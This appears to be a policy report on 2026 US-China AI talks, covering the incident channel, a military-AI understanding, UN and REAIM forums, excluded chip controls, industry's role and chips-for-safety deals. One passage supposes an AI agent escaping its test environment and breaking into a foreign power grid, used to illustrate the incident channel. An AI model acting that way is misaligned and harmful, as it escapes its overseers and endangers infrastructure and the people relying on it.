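The easiest topics to discuss concern people whom neither government controls. Both countries could suffer if a terrorist group used a Chinese model to design a pathogen or an American one to shut down a port, and better safeguards in one country would not weaken the other. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the September talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi called on both sides to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI." Bessent had said something similar about non-state actors in May.

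Testing belongs to the same group of topics. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. An evaluator might give a model a hundred pieces of faulty software and count how many flaws it can exploit, or ask it for help with a nerve agent and see whether its safeguards block the request. Officials can describe how they build such a test without disclosing a particular model's score, but the details of a biological weapons test still reveal which steps its designers think are hard.

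Cyberattacks are harder for the two governments to discuss. Stanciuc cites a report by Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper, that the American side meant to raise attacks directed by AI and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Sharing could work against criminals, but each government also suspects the other of attacks, and explaining in detail how it detects AI-driven intrusions would show the other what to avoid. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and Beijing makes similar accusations against Washington.

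The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks so far, but it is still largely undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Stan likewise found no definition of an incident in the White House fact sheet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

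Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets out of its test environment and breaks into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from a data centre in Virginia, but they can't tell from the traffic who is behind it. A quick message through such a channel, saying that a private company has lost control of an agent and giving technical details to help stop it, could keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack.

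Beijing would still have to believe the message. A government that had attacked the grid on purpose might send the same one, so the details would matter more than the assurance. Washington would be most reluctant to share those details, because they would reveal that an American laboratory has a model able to break into power grids, and perhaps how it does so. Both governments would be tempted to wait until they fully understood the incident, and by then the warning might be of little use.

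Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the channel with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. US-China experience with such links is discouraging. When American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreed list of incidents that each side must report would make silence more awkward, but either side could still refuse to answer.

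### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Bessent is the main public source for what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI. He described it in three ways in one interview, which AsiaOne quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- super intelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

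The three rules differ in scope. The first covers every military decision, including a single drone's choice of target. The second allows full autonomy in any action that isn't major. The third applies only to the launch of a major operation, so it would let software run everything after an officer gives the order.

The war with Iran shows how much the choice of wording matters. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with help from the Maven system. Under the third wording, the order to begin the campaign would have satisfied the rule for every target. Under the first, a human would have had to take part in each decision, but Bessent's wording doesn't specify how large a part. One officer approving every target around the clock would have had about four minutes for each. A large staff could spend longer on each target, or it could just approve them faster. Humans were also involved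 in the strike on the Iranian school, which Wilkins blames on AI targeting.

"Major" is just as open to interpretation. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles is presumably too small to count, and an invasion of Taiwan is certainly large enough. Most of the uses that worry planners fall between the two, such as a swarm of 80 drones, a blockade, or a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity. AsiaOne says the understanding includes "other safeguards" but names none. Bessent did not describe any procedure for checking that either side complies, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

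China's official account does not mention an understanding on military AI. In the official English text, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more, prevent AI's security risks and ensure that it is "always under human control". This appears among his own remarks, not in the list of things the two sides agreed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) uses "safety risks" instead of security risks, but the difference means little because Chinese normally uses one word for both.

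Xi's phrase was not new either, since China's account of the White House talks in September already said that AI must stay under human control. A reader of only the Chinese texts would conclude that Xi was repeating a general principle in Shenzhen. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the statement on nuclear weapons.

Bessent may have turned a general remark into a military promise, or Xi may have agreed to more than Beijing chose to publish. The second is quite possible, because the substance of the understanding matches what China's defence ministry said publicly in March 2026. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could put the understanding in writing. Until that happens, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a view both leaders probably share than as a commitment that either could hold the other to.

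The nuclear statement of 2024 is clearer because it covers one decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, which very few people in either country can make. But it leaves out a good deal, including any limit on the use of AI in early warning. A president who personally decides whether to launch may therefore be relying on an AI system to determine whether missiles are on their way.

Trump and Xi could agree on a rule of this kind without settling anything about chips, because it would govern what commanders do, however many AI chips they have. Neither military would have to give up a weapon it is known to have. Both leaders also have their own reasons to want the rule. The Communist Party's control over the PLA is central to Xi's power, and no American president would want software to start a war. MacCarthy and Schonander make a similar point about the 2024 statement. They say each side thought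 the restraint wise in itself, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

Bessent also kept the two subjects apart. He said the rule had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead and said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. A stricter rule, such as a limit on how many targets an AI system may propose each day or how many agents an armed force may run at once, would have been harder to separate from chips. The governments would have been arguing about computing power, and each would have wanted to see the other's data centres.

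### Military AI at the United Nations and REAIM

Neither country has accepted a binding limit on military AI in a larger forum. The two main such forums are the United Nations and REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of conferences that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

At the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use of military AI. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States was among about 60 countries that supported a more detailed "blueprint for action", while China attended but did not support it. Both countries attended the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but neither signed the declaration, which 35 of the 85 countries present supported. None of these texts was legally binding or set a limit on chips.

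The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, and work by consensus. China says it favours a ban, but its 2022 working paper defines the banned weapons very narrowly. The ban would cover only weapons that are lethal, run without human intervention through the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn and extend their own abilities in ways their makers did not expect. Few militaries would want a drone they could not switch off, and any drone with an off switch would be exempt, so China can support this ban while continuing to order drone swarms.

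The United States has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons and argues that the existing laws of war are enough. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in November 2025 it voted against that year's text in committee. The text passed that stage with 156 votes in favour and five against, and the five included Russia and North Korea but not China.

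The Trump administration objects to the forum for AI talks as much as to their contents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the SI Dialogue but wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The administration has also asked the G20 to leave AI ungoverned. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

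China wants rules made mainly through the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly. There it can criticise American military AI before a sympathetic audience, and its working paper defines the weapons to be banned so narrowly that a ban would barely constrain it. The American position is blunter but not obviously more permissive in practice, since the Pentagon's directive already applies and no ban of the kind China proposes exists.

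An understanding between the two presidents suits both better than either forum. Trump can present it as a deal he made himself, without any international body. Xi can say that the United States accepts China's principle of human control. The understanding includes no definition, partly because neither president has to defend one in front of a hundred other governments.

### What Washington keeps out of the AI talks

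Chip controls are the largest exclusion and, in Stanciuc's words, the subject that Beijing has "most consistently wanted reopened".

China keeps raising chip export controls in other meetings. On 6 November, ten days before the rule on remote access, He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and Greer and expressed China's "serious concern" about recent American restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not specify which ones. The three men had also led the September talks on AI, so the same officials meet in both settings, even though export controls are excluded from the AI talks. Xi made the point more gently at the White House, saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other". Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as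 trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls was still open after a day of hugs and hand-holding in Shenzhen.

Washington probably leaves computing power out of the talks because it sees little to gain from discussing how much of its large lead to give up. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

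The governments also avoid talking about access to the best American models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the company's Mythos model. In June the US government restricted foreign access to both Mythos and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, but as of July only approved American users could use Mythos 5. There is a real safety argument for sharing such a model, because Chinese banks and power companies could use it to find flaws in their own systems before criminals do. But the PLA could also use it to find flaws in American systems. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, calls the idea of sharing it "politically radioactive" in Washington.

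Two other subjects are marginal to the agenda. The first is intellectual property protection, which Asia Times expected to be among the main topics in September. American companies complain that Chinese rivals train models on the outputs of theirs, but Xinhua's summary of the September agreements on AI does not mention the issue. The second is China's practice of publishing its models for anyone to download. This is a safety concern because criminals can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, but MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure over this as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

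Apart from the rule about humans, the two armed forces' own use of AI does not appear on the agenda, though nobody has announced that it is excluded. The promised work on military crisis communications might cover an accident with an AI-controlled drone or submarine, since it would cover accidents with other drones and submarines, but the public announcements do not say so.

### A test for what gets on the agenda

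Neither government has explained how it chooses topics. In this report's analysis, two considerations explain most of the choices: whether an agreement on the topic would make one country stronger relative to the other, and whether a useful discussion would reveal what either country's systems can do.

| Topic | Would agreement shift relative strength? | Would discussion expose capabilities? | Position in early December 2026 |
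|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Hardly | Slightly | On the agenda |
| Methods of testing models | Slightly | Slightly, if officials withhold results | On the agenda |
| Alerts about incidents | Hardly | Yes, if they are detailed | Channel agreed, but without definitions |
| Human control of nuclear use | No | No | Joint statement in 2024 |
| Humans in major military action | Hardly, as Bessent words it | No | Announced by the American side |
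| The two states' own cyber operations | Yes | Yes | No announced agreement |
| AI in targeting and drones | Possibly | Yes | No announced agreement |
| Access to the best American models | Yes | Yes | Restricted by Washington |
| Chip and chipmaking controls | Yes | Slightly | Excluded by Washington |

The two governments agreed on the incident channel in a week, but two months later they had not publicly defined an incident. This may be because both sides want warnings, but a good warning describes what a model did. Military topics also differ in how much each side would have to reveal about its systems. A president can promise that a human will give the order without describing any system, but a rule on how drones choose targets would require each side to explain how its drones work.

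The first question is the main obstacle to discussing chips, because American officials count any computing power China gains as a possible gain for the PLA. A safety standard for laboratories, by contrast, need not give either country an advantage.

The test has two limits. First, only the country with something to lose wants a topic excluded. China would gladly discuss chip controls, but they are left out because Washington can refuse. Second, both governments have bargained over things that affect their strength when they got enough in return, as they did with the affiliates rule and rare earths in 2025. But officials made that deal in trade talks. The AI talks have so far involved no such exchange, and a government has no reason to give up an advantage there for nothing.

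The exclusion of chip controls has seemed less likely to be an accident of who negotiates since November, when the Commerce Department credited the Treasury with helping to write the rule on remote access. The Commerce Department runs export controls, and Bessent and Greer work elsewhere, but Bessent could presumably discuss chips if the president wanted him to. The test will have been wrong if the SI Dialogue takes up chip controls, in Miami or afterwards, without any Chinese concession in return.

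### Whether the agenda is too narrow

MacCarthy and Schonander want narrow talks in which specialists from both governments meet regularly to compare how they find and reduce three kinds of risk: offensive cyber abilities, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could damage critical infrastructure. They do not want a negotiation, a treaty or even shared norms. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt a safeguard because it considers the safeguard worthwhile, whether or not the other does the same.

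This separation has practical advantages. A government that promises nothing in return has less need to check whether the other side is cheating, so the talks can begin without trust or inspections. Members of Congress who want tighter chip controls can support the talks. A dispute over export rules is less likely to end them, as long as both sides keep the two issues separate. The researchers Christina Knight and Carnegie's Scott Singer likewise suggest starting with a shared understanding of the risks and best practices for reducing them.

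Geneva is the main evidence for this view, though a single meeting cannot show much. September is somewhat better evidence. With chips excluded, the two sides agreed on a dialogue and a channel within a week, and China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The separation between chips and the AI dialogue has held so far. In Shenzhen, three days after the US issued its remote access rule, Xi still spoke of closer coordination on AI.

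Others want the talks to go further but still leave out chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, agrees that the talks should not cover export controls, but he hopes for agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism in which the governments "define red lines" on matters including AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and autonomous escalation between armed forces. MacCarthy and Schonander respond that both ideas are too ambitious for governments that barely trust each other, and that red lines might come later.

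A wider objection is that the agenda leaves out what the two governments fear most. Washington restricts chips because of the PLA, and Beijing objects to American military AI. Terrorists using chatbots are a real danger, but these two states have nuclear weapons, large navies in the same waters and a dispute over Taiwan, and they are bringing AI into intelligence, planning and targeting. If an AI error ever kills a great many people in both countries, it may well happen during a military crisis, when neither side will want to explain what its systems are doing. Starting with problems on which agreement is easy can delay discussion of this risk for years.

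Chip controls are also part of this objection, because they give Chinese companies a reason to hurry and to save computing power wherever they can, perhaps by running fewer safety tests. If the United States discusses shared risks with China while imposing new restrictions, China may conclude that the talks are also meant to slow it down. Asia Times describes Chinese state media and commentators who say Washington asked for talks because it fears losing its lead, and who expect tighter controls whatever happens in the talks.

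The objection is much stronger for military use than for chips. Chip controls already have a forum in the trade talks, where each side has something to offer and officials are used to bargaining. Moving them into the SI Dialogue would probably bring back the Geneva problem. It would also encourage each side to withhold safety measures in exchange for concessions, although some people favour such a trade. Military AI has no comparable forum. The closest is the armed forces' crisis communications, which were designed for ships and aircraft.

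The governments could state that the incident channel also covers AI failures in military systems, and that a warning need only include the system's location, the fact that it is out of control, and how to stay clear of it. This modest addition would pass both parts of the test. If a Chinese underwater drone went off course near Guam, Beijing could send that warning without explaining what had been guiding the drone or whose chips it contained.

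## Why chip companies and their executives may be kept out of the talks

Only officials negotiated on AI in 2026, as far as either government has disclosed. The heads of the largest American chip companies dined with both presidents, and Nvidia's chief executive flew to Beijing with the US president, but neither government has named a chip executive as a negotiator or an adviser. Neither is known to have a rule against including them. There are several possible reasons for leaving them out, some much better than others.

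### Where the executives appeared

Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American side in New York in September, according to Xinhua's *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (张, 2026). Greer and Li Chenggang joined them. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The AI talks therefore grew out of trade talks, where governments are used to hearing from business. In Shenzhen, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat on either side of Trump. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) notes that both men's departments had helped draft the new chip restrictions.

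Jensen Huang was a late addition to the May trip. He boarded Air Force One in Alaska, according to the Associated Press report *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (Chan, 2026). Al Jazeera's *Trump heads to China amid Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that he went hoping to unlock stalled H200 sales and that no breakthrough followed. Apple's Tim Cook also travelled. Greer said afterwards that chip controls had not come up, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

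At the White House state dinner on 24 September, Huang and Lisa Su, the head of AMD, sat at the presidents' table with Cook and Elon Musk, while Vice President JD Vance sat elsewhere. The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026) claims in its subheading that AI safety and chip trade "dominated the table talk", but the article doesn't report anything anyone at that table said about either. Before the dinner, Gold (2026) wrote in *AI titans to attend Xi White House dinner* that a separate White House meeting with AI chief executives was under discussion.

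Huang had resigned by the time of the Shenzhen summit. *China's tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Musk travelled with Trump and that nearly a fifth of the foreign participants at a business conference in the city that week came from American companies. That conference was separate from the presidents' meeting.

These appearances gave the executives access to the presidents but no formal part in the talks. A dinner guest may get two hours of a president's attention but cannot commit the government to anything. An adviser to a delegation may see both sides' proposals and can tell the negotiators what is wrong with them, while a negotiator can make and accept offers. Huang's role in May was closest to that of a salesman on a trade mission, since he had a product to sell and Beijing was holding up the sale.

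China kept its companies further from the talks. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that Chinese business leaders did not accompany Xi on his state visit to Washington. But He Lifeng hardly needs a Huawei executive beside him to defend the company's interests, because his government already steers Chinese buyers towards Huawei's chips.

### What American law allows

Before the Shenzhen trip, an unnamed US official quoted by Stan said, "We do not negotiate American export controls." This is the nearest thing to an official position. It rules out export controls as a subject of the talks, but it would not stop an Nvidia engineer from advising Bessent on how to test a model.

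The Trade Act of 1974 is one of two general laws that are more relevant. It set up committees through which companies advise the government on trade negotiations. Committee members may join a delegation as advisers if the delegation's head agrees, but they may not speak or negotiate for the United States. Lawyers could argue over whether an AI dialogue counts as a trade negotiation, though China's commerce ministry evidently treats it as a trade matter.

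The other law makes it a crime for federal employees, including temporary ones, to work on particular matters that would affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. If Trump had made Huang a temporary official and sent him to negotiate over the H200, Huang would almost certainly have needed one. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, a technology investor who had become its adviser on AI. Keeping chip executives out of the talks is therefore best understood as a practice, which a president could change for a particular person.

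### Nvidia's money in China

The most obvious reason to keep a company like Nvidia out of the talks is that its income depends on the outcome. According to Chan, Nvidia once had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips. Its financial reports show how much that share was worth.

| Period | Nvidia's sales | Share of all its revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022, before the controls | $7.1 billion in China, all products | 26% |
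| Year to January 2025, under the early controls | $17.1 billion in China, all products | 13% |
| February to April 2025, before and just after the H20 needed a licence | $4.6 billion of H20s | 10% |
| August to October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | 0.1% |

Nvidia's sales in China more than doubled under the early controls because demand for AI chips was rising fast and Nvidia could still sell weakened versions. Sales there collapsed in 2025. The licence requirement for the H20 cost the company $2.5 billion in lost sales that spring, The News International reports, on top of the $4.5 billion charge. After Washington relented, China's warnings about the H20 discouraged buyers.

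Huang told investors in August 2025 that China could have been worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if it had been able to offer competitive products. A smaller figure follows from the H200 approvals. Ten Chinese buyers could order up to 75,000 chips each, and at about $30,000 a chip the full amount would come to

10 × 75,000 × $30,000 = $22.5 billion.

With that much at stake, Huang can't be expected to be indifferent to whether a deal goes through. He has long argued that selling American chips helps the United States. He may sincerely believe this, and he may be right, but he would have the same reason to say it if he were wrong.

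The US government wants to permit some chip sales to China and block others, and Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake in that decision. Presidents take along other executives with something to sell, and a Boeing executive also gains from an aircraft order. But Washington wants China to buy as many airliners as possible, so Boeing and the government have the same goal.

The government also has a financial interest in the chip sales it is supposed to judge impartially. Its 25% share of a full set of H200 orders would be about $5.6 billion. That is less than 0.1% of federal spending, so it probably has little effect on Bessent's judgement.

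### Applying for licences while advising on the rules

Nvidia depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security for its export licences. If the company also advised the delegation, it would learn what limits the government was considering before anyone else.

Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to fit under published limits, as any competent company would have done. If the two governments were privately discussing sales of chips with a TPP of up to 25,000, a supplier that heard the number in spring could have a product ready when they announced it in autumn, while a rival that learned it from the announcement would be months behind. AMD would have good reason to complain if only Nvidia took part in the talks.

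Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, because those companies usually understand the product best. They normally guard against self-interested advice by also hearing from competitors and publishing the proposal for comment. Both are difficult during secret talks with a foreign government, so self-interest is a stronger reason to exclude suppliers from diplomacy than from ordinary rule-making.

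### Classified assessments

A negotiator judging whether a chip sale would help the PLA needs to see American intelligence assessments of how the PLA uses chips. The most useful evidence is likely to be secret, and showing it to a supplier with Chinese customers would be risky even if the supplier were loyal. A company that suddenly refused to deal with one Chinese distributor could reveal that American agencies were watching the distributor.

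Secrecy is a good reason to keep suppliers out of some meetings, but not to refuse their help altogether. The concern applies only to people who need to see the assessments, and an engineer can explain how quickly 5,000 H200s would run a targeting model without knowing whether the PLA has such a model. The government also gives security clearances to many people in industry, including those who advise the Bureau of Industry and Security.

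### Foreign intelligence and Huang's resignation

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, six days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation over possible chip diversion. Chan cites New York Times reporting that US officials suspect the former executive of being a Chinese agent recruited to influence Nvidia to make its best chips more available to China. Beijing calls the allegation "unsubstantiated". Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that Trump had announced an FBI investigation, and that Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Huang has told Congress that he shared no sensitive information.

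The spying allegations seem to have had little direct effect on the talks. Senior US officials told reporters before the trip that Trump did not plan to confront Xi about them, and Bessent said afterwards that they had not come up in the two presidents' meeting, AsiaOne reports. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman publicly accused the United States of inventing spy stories to justify technology restrictions.

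Huang's resignation can't explain why he was absent from the negotiations in New York almost two months earlier, when he was still welcome at the presidents' table. At most it explains his absence from Shenzhen, though CNA's *Musk expected to join Trump at APEC; Huang's participation in doubt* (2026) shows that his place on that trip was already uncertain the day before he resigned.

The general security argument does not depend on the allegation being true. The head of a chip company who wants to sell in China has to meet Chinese customers and officials. In July 2025, for example, Huang met China's commerce minister in Beijing within days of Washington's decision to allow H20 sales again. Any competent intelligence service would take an interest in such a person, and would gain more if that person also knew the American negotiating position.

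Officials are obvious targets too, but those with clearances must go through background checks and report many of their foreign contacts, and they can lose their jobs if they don't. A chief executive without a clearance has no such duties. Shaoyu Yuan of New York University told Chan that American strategy had focused on protecting the hardware and had overlooked access to leaders like Huang. That is a reason to vet anyone who advises a delegation, whatever their industry.

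### The signal to Beijing

If Nvidia's chief executive sat next to Bessent at the talks, He Lifeng would have trouble believing Bessent's assurances that chip controls were off the agenda. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024 was motivated to get export controls lifted. A chip supplier's presence would encourage the same hope and could shift the discussion from AI safety to what China might get in exchange for it.

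The events of 2026 only modestly support this argument. Huang was in Beijing in May and at dinner with Xi in September, yet the Americans kept chip controls out of the September AI talks. Beijing was also turning down the chip he most wanted to sell, which made his presence less tempting than it would have been in 2024. In May the administration may have wanted to send the signal, because it had already approved the sales.

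By November the politics had changed. Yuan said he doubted that anybody in Washington wanted "to be seen as loosening the controls", and several congressional Democrats had asked the Commerce Department to stop all exports of advanced AI chips to China. Including a chip executive in the delegation would have signaled to Congress, as well as to Beijing, that the US might loosen the controls.

### Influence from outside the room

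Keeping suppliers out of the talks does little to limit their influence if they can call the president. Chan reports that Huang talked regularly with Trump throughout the president's second term, including at least twice in the week before he resigned. Political Wire's *Nvidia Fallout Looms Over Trump-Xi Meeting* (2026) quotes a New York Times description of Huang as "influential in shaping the president's views" on technological competition with China.

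Huang has negotiated with his own government in Washington over chip sales to China. In July 2025 he met Trump at the White House, and within a week Nvidia announced that it could resume H20 sales. Trump said in August that he had asked for 20% of the revenue and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. Nvidia also opposed a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and Congress left it out of the defence bill that December. Trump also allowed H200 sales to China that month. Huang's influence on these decisions is hard to measure, because Lutnick and others in the administration had their own reasons for allowing sales of older chips.

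On 13 November, Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List despite months of pressure from the Treasury, Defense and State departments (Garekar, 2026, *Nvidia affair will hang over Trump’s upcoming trip to Asia-Pacific*). Al Jazeera cites an Axios report that Lutnick had delayed a wider crackdown on companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick had not publicly explained himself by mid-November and is due to testify to Congress on 10 December. Neither article shows that Nvidia asked for the delay, but lawmakers who want to know how far suppliers influence chip policy will learn more from the Commerce Department's records than from the guest list of a state dinner.

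### What suppliers know

The case for involving suppliers is that officials make avoidable mistakes without them. A chip engineer could have predicted in an afternoon that the 2023 limit on TPP would leave room for a chip like the H20. (Nvidia's engineers, of course, had no reason to volunteer it.)

Suppliers would be most useful on practical questions. If China offered to let inspectors count the H200s in an Alibaba data centre, Bessent would need to know whether software can read each chip's serial number, whether the owner could fake that number, and how long it would take to check 75,000 chips. Nvidia's engineers know how they built the chip and what they could change in the next one.

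Chip companies may not know where all their chips end up. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, and its records may not show who buys from them. According to procurement notices seen by the news agency AFP and mentioned by Al Jazeera, a Chinese university linked to the defence establishment bought H200s through a third party in September and October 2026. The owner of a data centre may have better information than the chipmaker. Megaspeed, for example, has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

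The US government can also ask its own experts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs the El Capitan supercomputer, so it employs people who know how large clusters behave and fail. They have security clearances and don't earn more if China buys more chips. They don't know the unpublished details of Nvidia's designs, but they can tell when a supplier's answer is implausible.

### Advisory committees

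Companies can already give this sort of help through the Bureau of Industry and Security's technical advisory committees, which are made up mostly of people from industry and cover different kinds of controlled goods. The committee for information systems, including computers and chips, can advise on what a product does, whether foreign companies already make an equivalent, and whether a proposed control would work. Members serve for up to four years and need a secret-level clearance, so officials can discuss some classified matters with them in closed sessions.

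Such a committee addresses several objections to having suppliers in the talks. Competitors sit on it together and can correct one another, and members do not see the other government's offers unless officials choose to show them. Companies can also comment on the bureau's published rules. But a committee that meets a few times a year can't answer a question that He Lifeng raises during the talks and wants settled within hours. A delegation needs its own engineers for that, or people from industry with security clearances whom it can phone.

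The committees also share a weakness with every other route. Their members come largely from companies that want to export, and the people a bad decision would harm, such as sailors within range of Chinese missiles, have no seats.

### The chemical industry's example

The closest precedent for using industry's knowledge in arms control is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors into civilian chemical plants. It opened for signature in 1993 after more than a decade of serious work in Geneva. Like AI chips, some chemicals have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint pen ink but can be turned into mustard gas in one step, so a plant that makes it could serve either purpose.

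Government delegates negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they consulted chemical companies at length. In 1989 officials from more than 60 countries met industry representatives in Canberra, and many governments held trial inspections at working plants. Industry experts helped work out which chemicals companies should declare, in what quantities, and how an inspector could check a plant without learning its trade secrets. The American chemical industry's main association then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, and the Senate did so in 1997.

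The chemical companies also had money at stake, which gave them a reason to support the treaty. They earned little or nothing from chemical weapons and wanted people to stop associating them with poison gas. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and the American association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. Nvidia's position is nearly the opposite. The chips that worry the US government are its main product, and a strict agreement would reduce its sales.

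The chemical model could still fit if Washington made inspections or tracking a condition of selling chips to China, because Nvidia would want those checks to work well enough for the sales to continue. Its advice on how to design them might then be quite good. Its advice on whether to allow the sales would still deserve suspicion, and so would any claim that a particular check was technically impossible, since a burdensome check could put off customers. American officials would have only AMD and a handful of others to ask for comparison, while the chemical negotiators could compare answers from companies in many countries.

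### Whether AI developers are any different

Singer wants the US government to work closely with frontier AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to prepare for AI talks with China, "while being aware of companies' own interests". He thinks the two countries should start with how to test models for extreme risks, which the developers know most about. He also expects the developers to help keep officials from accidentally giving away trade secrets or sensitive information. Under his proposal, the two sides could discuss how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that get the model to disclose sensitive data.

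On that subject the developers' interests mostly match the government's, since neither wants to show Chinese companies how the best American models work. But an American developer would save money if the two governments adopted the tests it already runs, and it would gain an advantage if those tests were hard for Chinese developers to pass.

OpenAI and Anthropic have as real a conflict of interest over chip controls as Nvidia does, but theirs favors tighter controls. They do not offer their models in China, and they compete with Chinese models elsewhere. Tighter controls would slow their Chinese competitors and might also leave more chips for American buyers while factories can't meet demand. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for strict controls for years. He may be right, but his company would benefit from them.

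The US government also regulates AI developers. In 2026 it decided which foreigners could use Anthropic's Mythos, and the Pentagon chooses which companies' models run on its classified networks. A developer that wants a favourable decision on either has a reason to tell officials what they want to hear.

The advice a delegation received would depend on which developers it consulted. The News International reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI favours shared standards, including agreed triggers for slowing down development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks laboratories can set their own pace. Both attended the September dinner, but Amodei, who wants stricter safety rules, did not. A delegation that consulted only the guests would have missed one of the main positions in the American debate.

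Excluding people by subject would make more sense than excluding them by industry. Nvidia's engineers could then explain how a data centre keeps count of its chips but have no say on how many China may buy, and Anthropic's could describe how to test an AI model for biological weapons risks but stay out of any discussion of export limits. This approach would be hardest to apply to Musk, whose companies buy huge numbers of AI chips and supply the Pentagon with Grok, while Tesla makes nearly half the cars it sells at a factory in Shanghai. He has already raised the idea of the two countries reviewing each other's AI models. A rule that kept out only chip suppliers would not apply to him.

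## Whether chip access could be traded for safety commitments

In a chips-for-safety deal, the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, such as testing every powerful model before release. Neither government has publicly offered such a deal, and the United States kept chip controls out of the September 2026 talks. But former officials and researchers have argued all year about whether China would keep its commitments and how much the United States would lose by easing the controls.

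### Pressure before any agreement

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire argues that Washington should talk to Beijing only about safety while closing every gap in the chip controls. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists using AI models, so it won't accept limits that slow it down while it still hopes to catch up. He estimates that China is eight months behind and that tighter controls could extend that to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then want limits on American AI enough to accept some on its own, and would comply for fear of reprisal. If Washington loosened the controls first, he argues, it could only hope that China complied.

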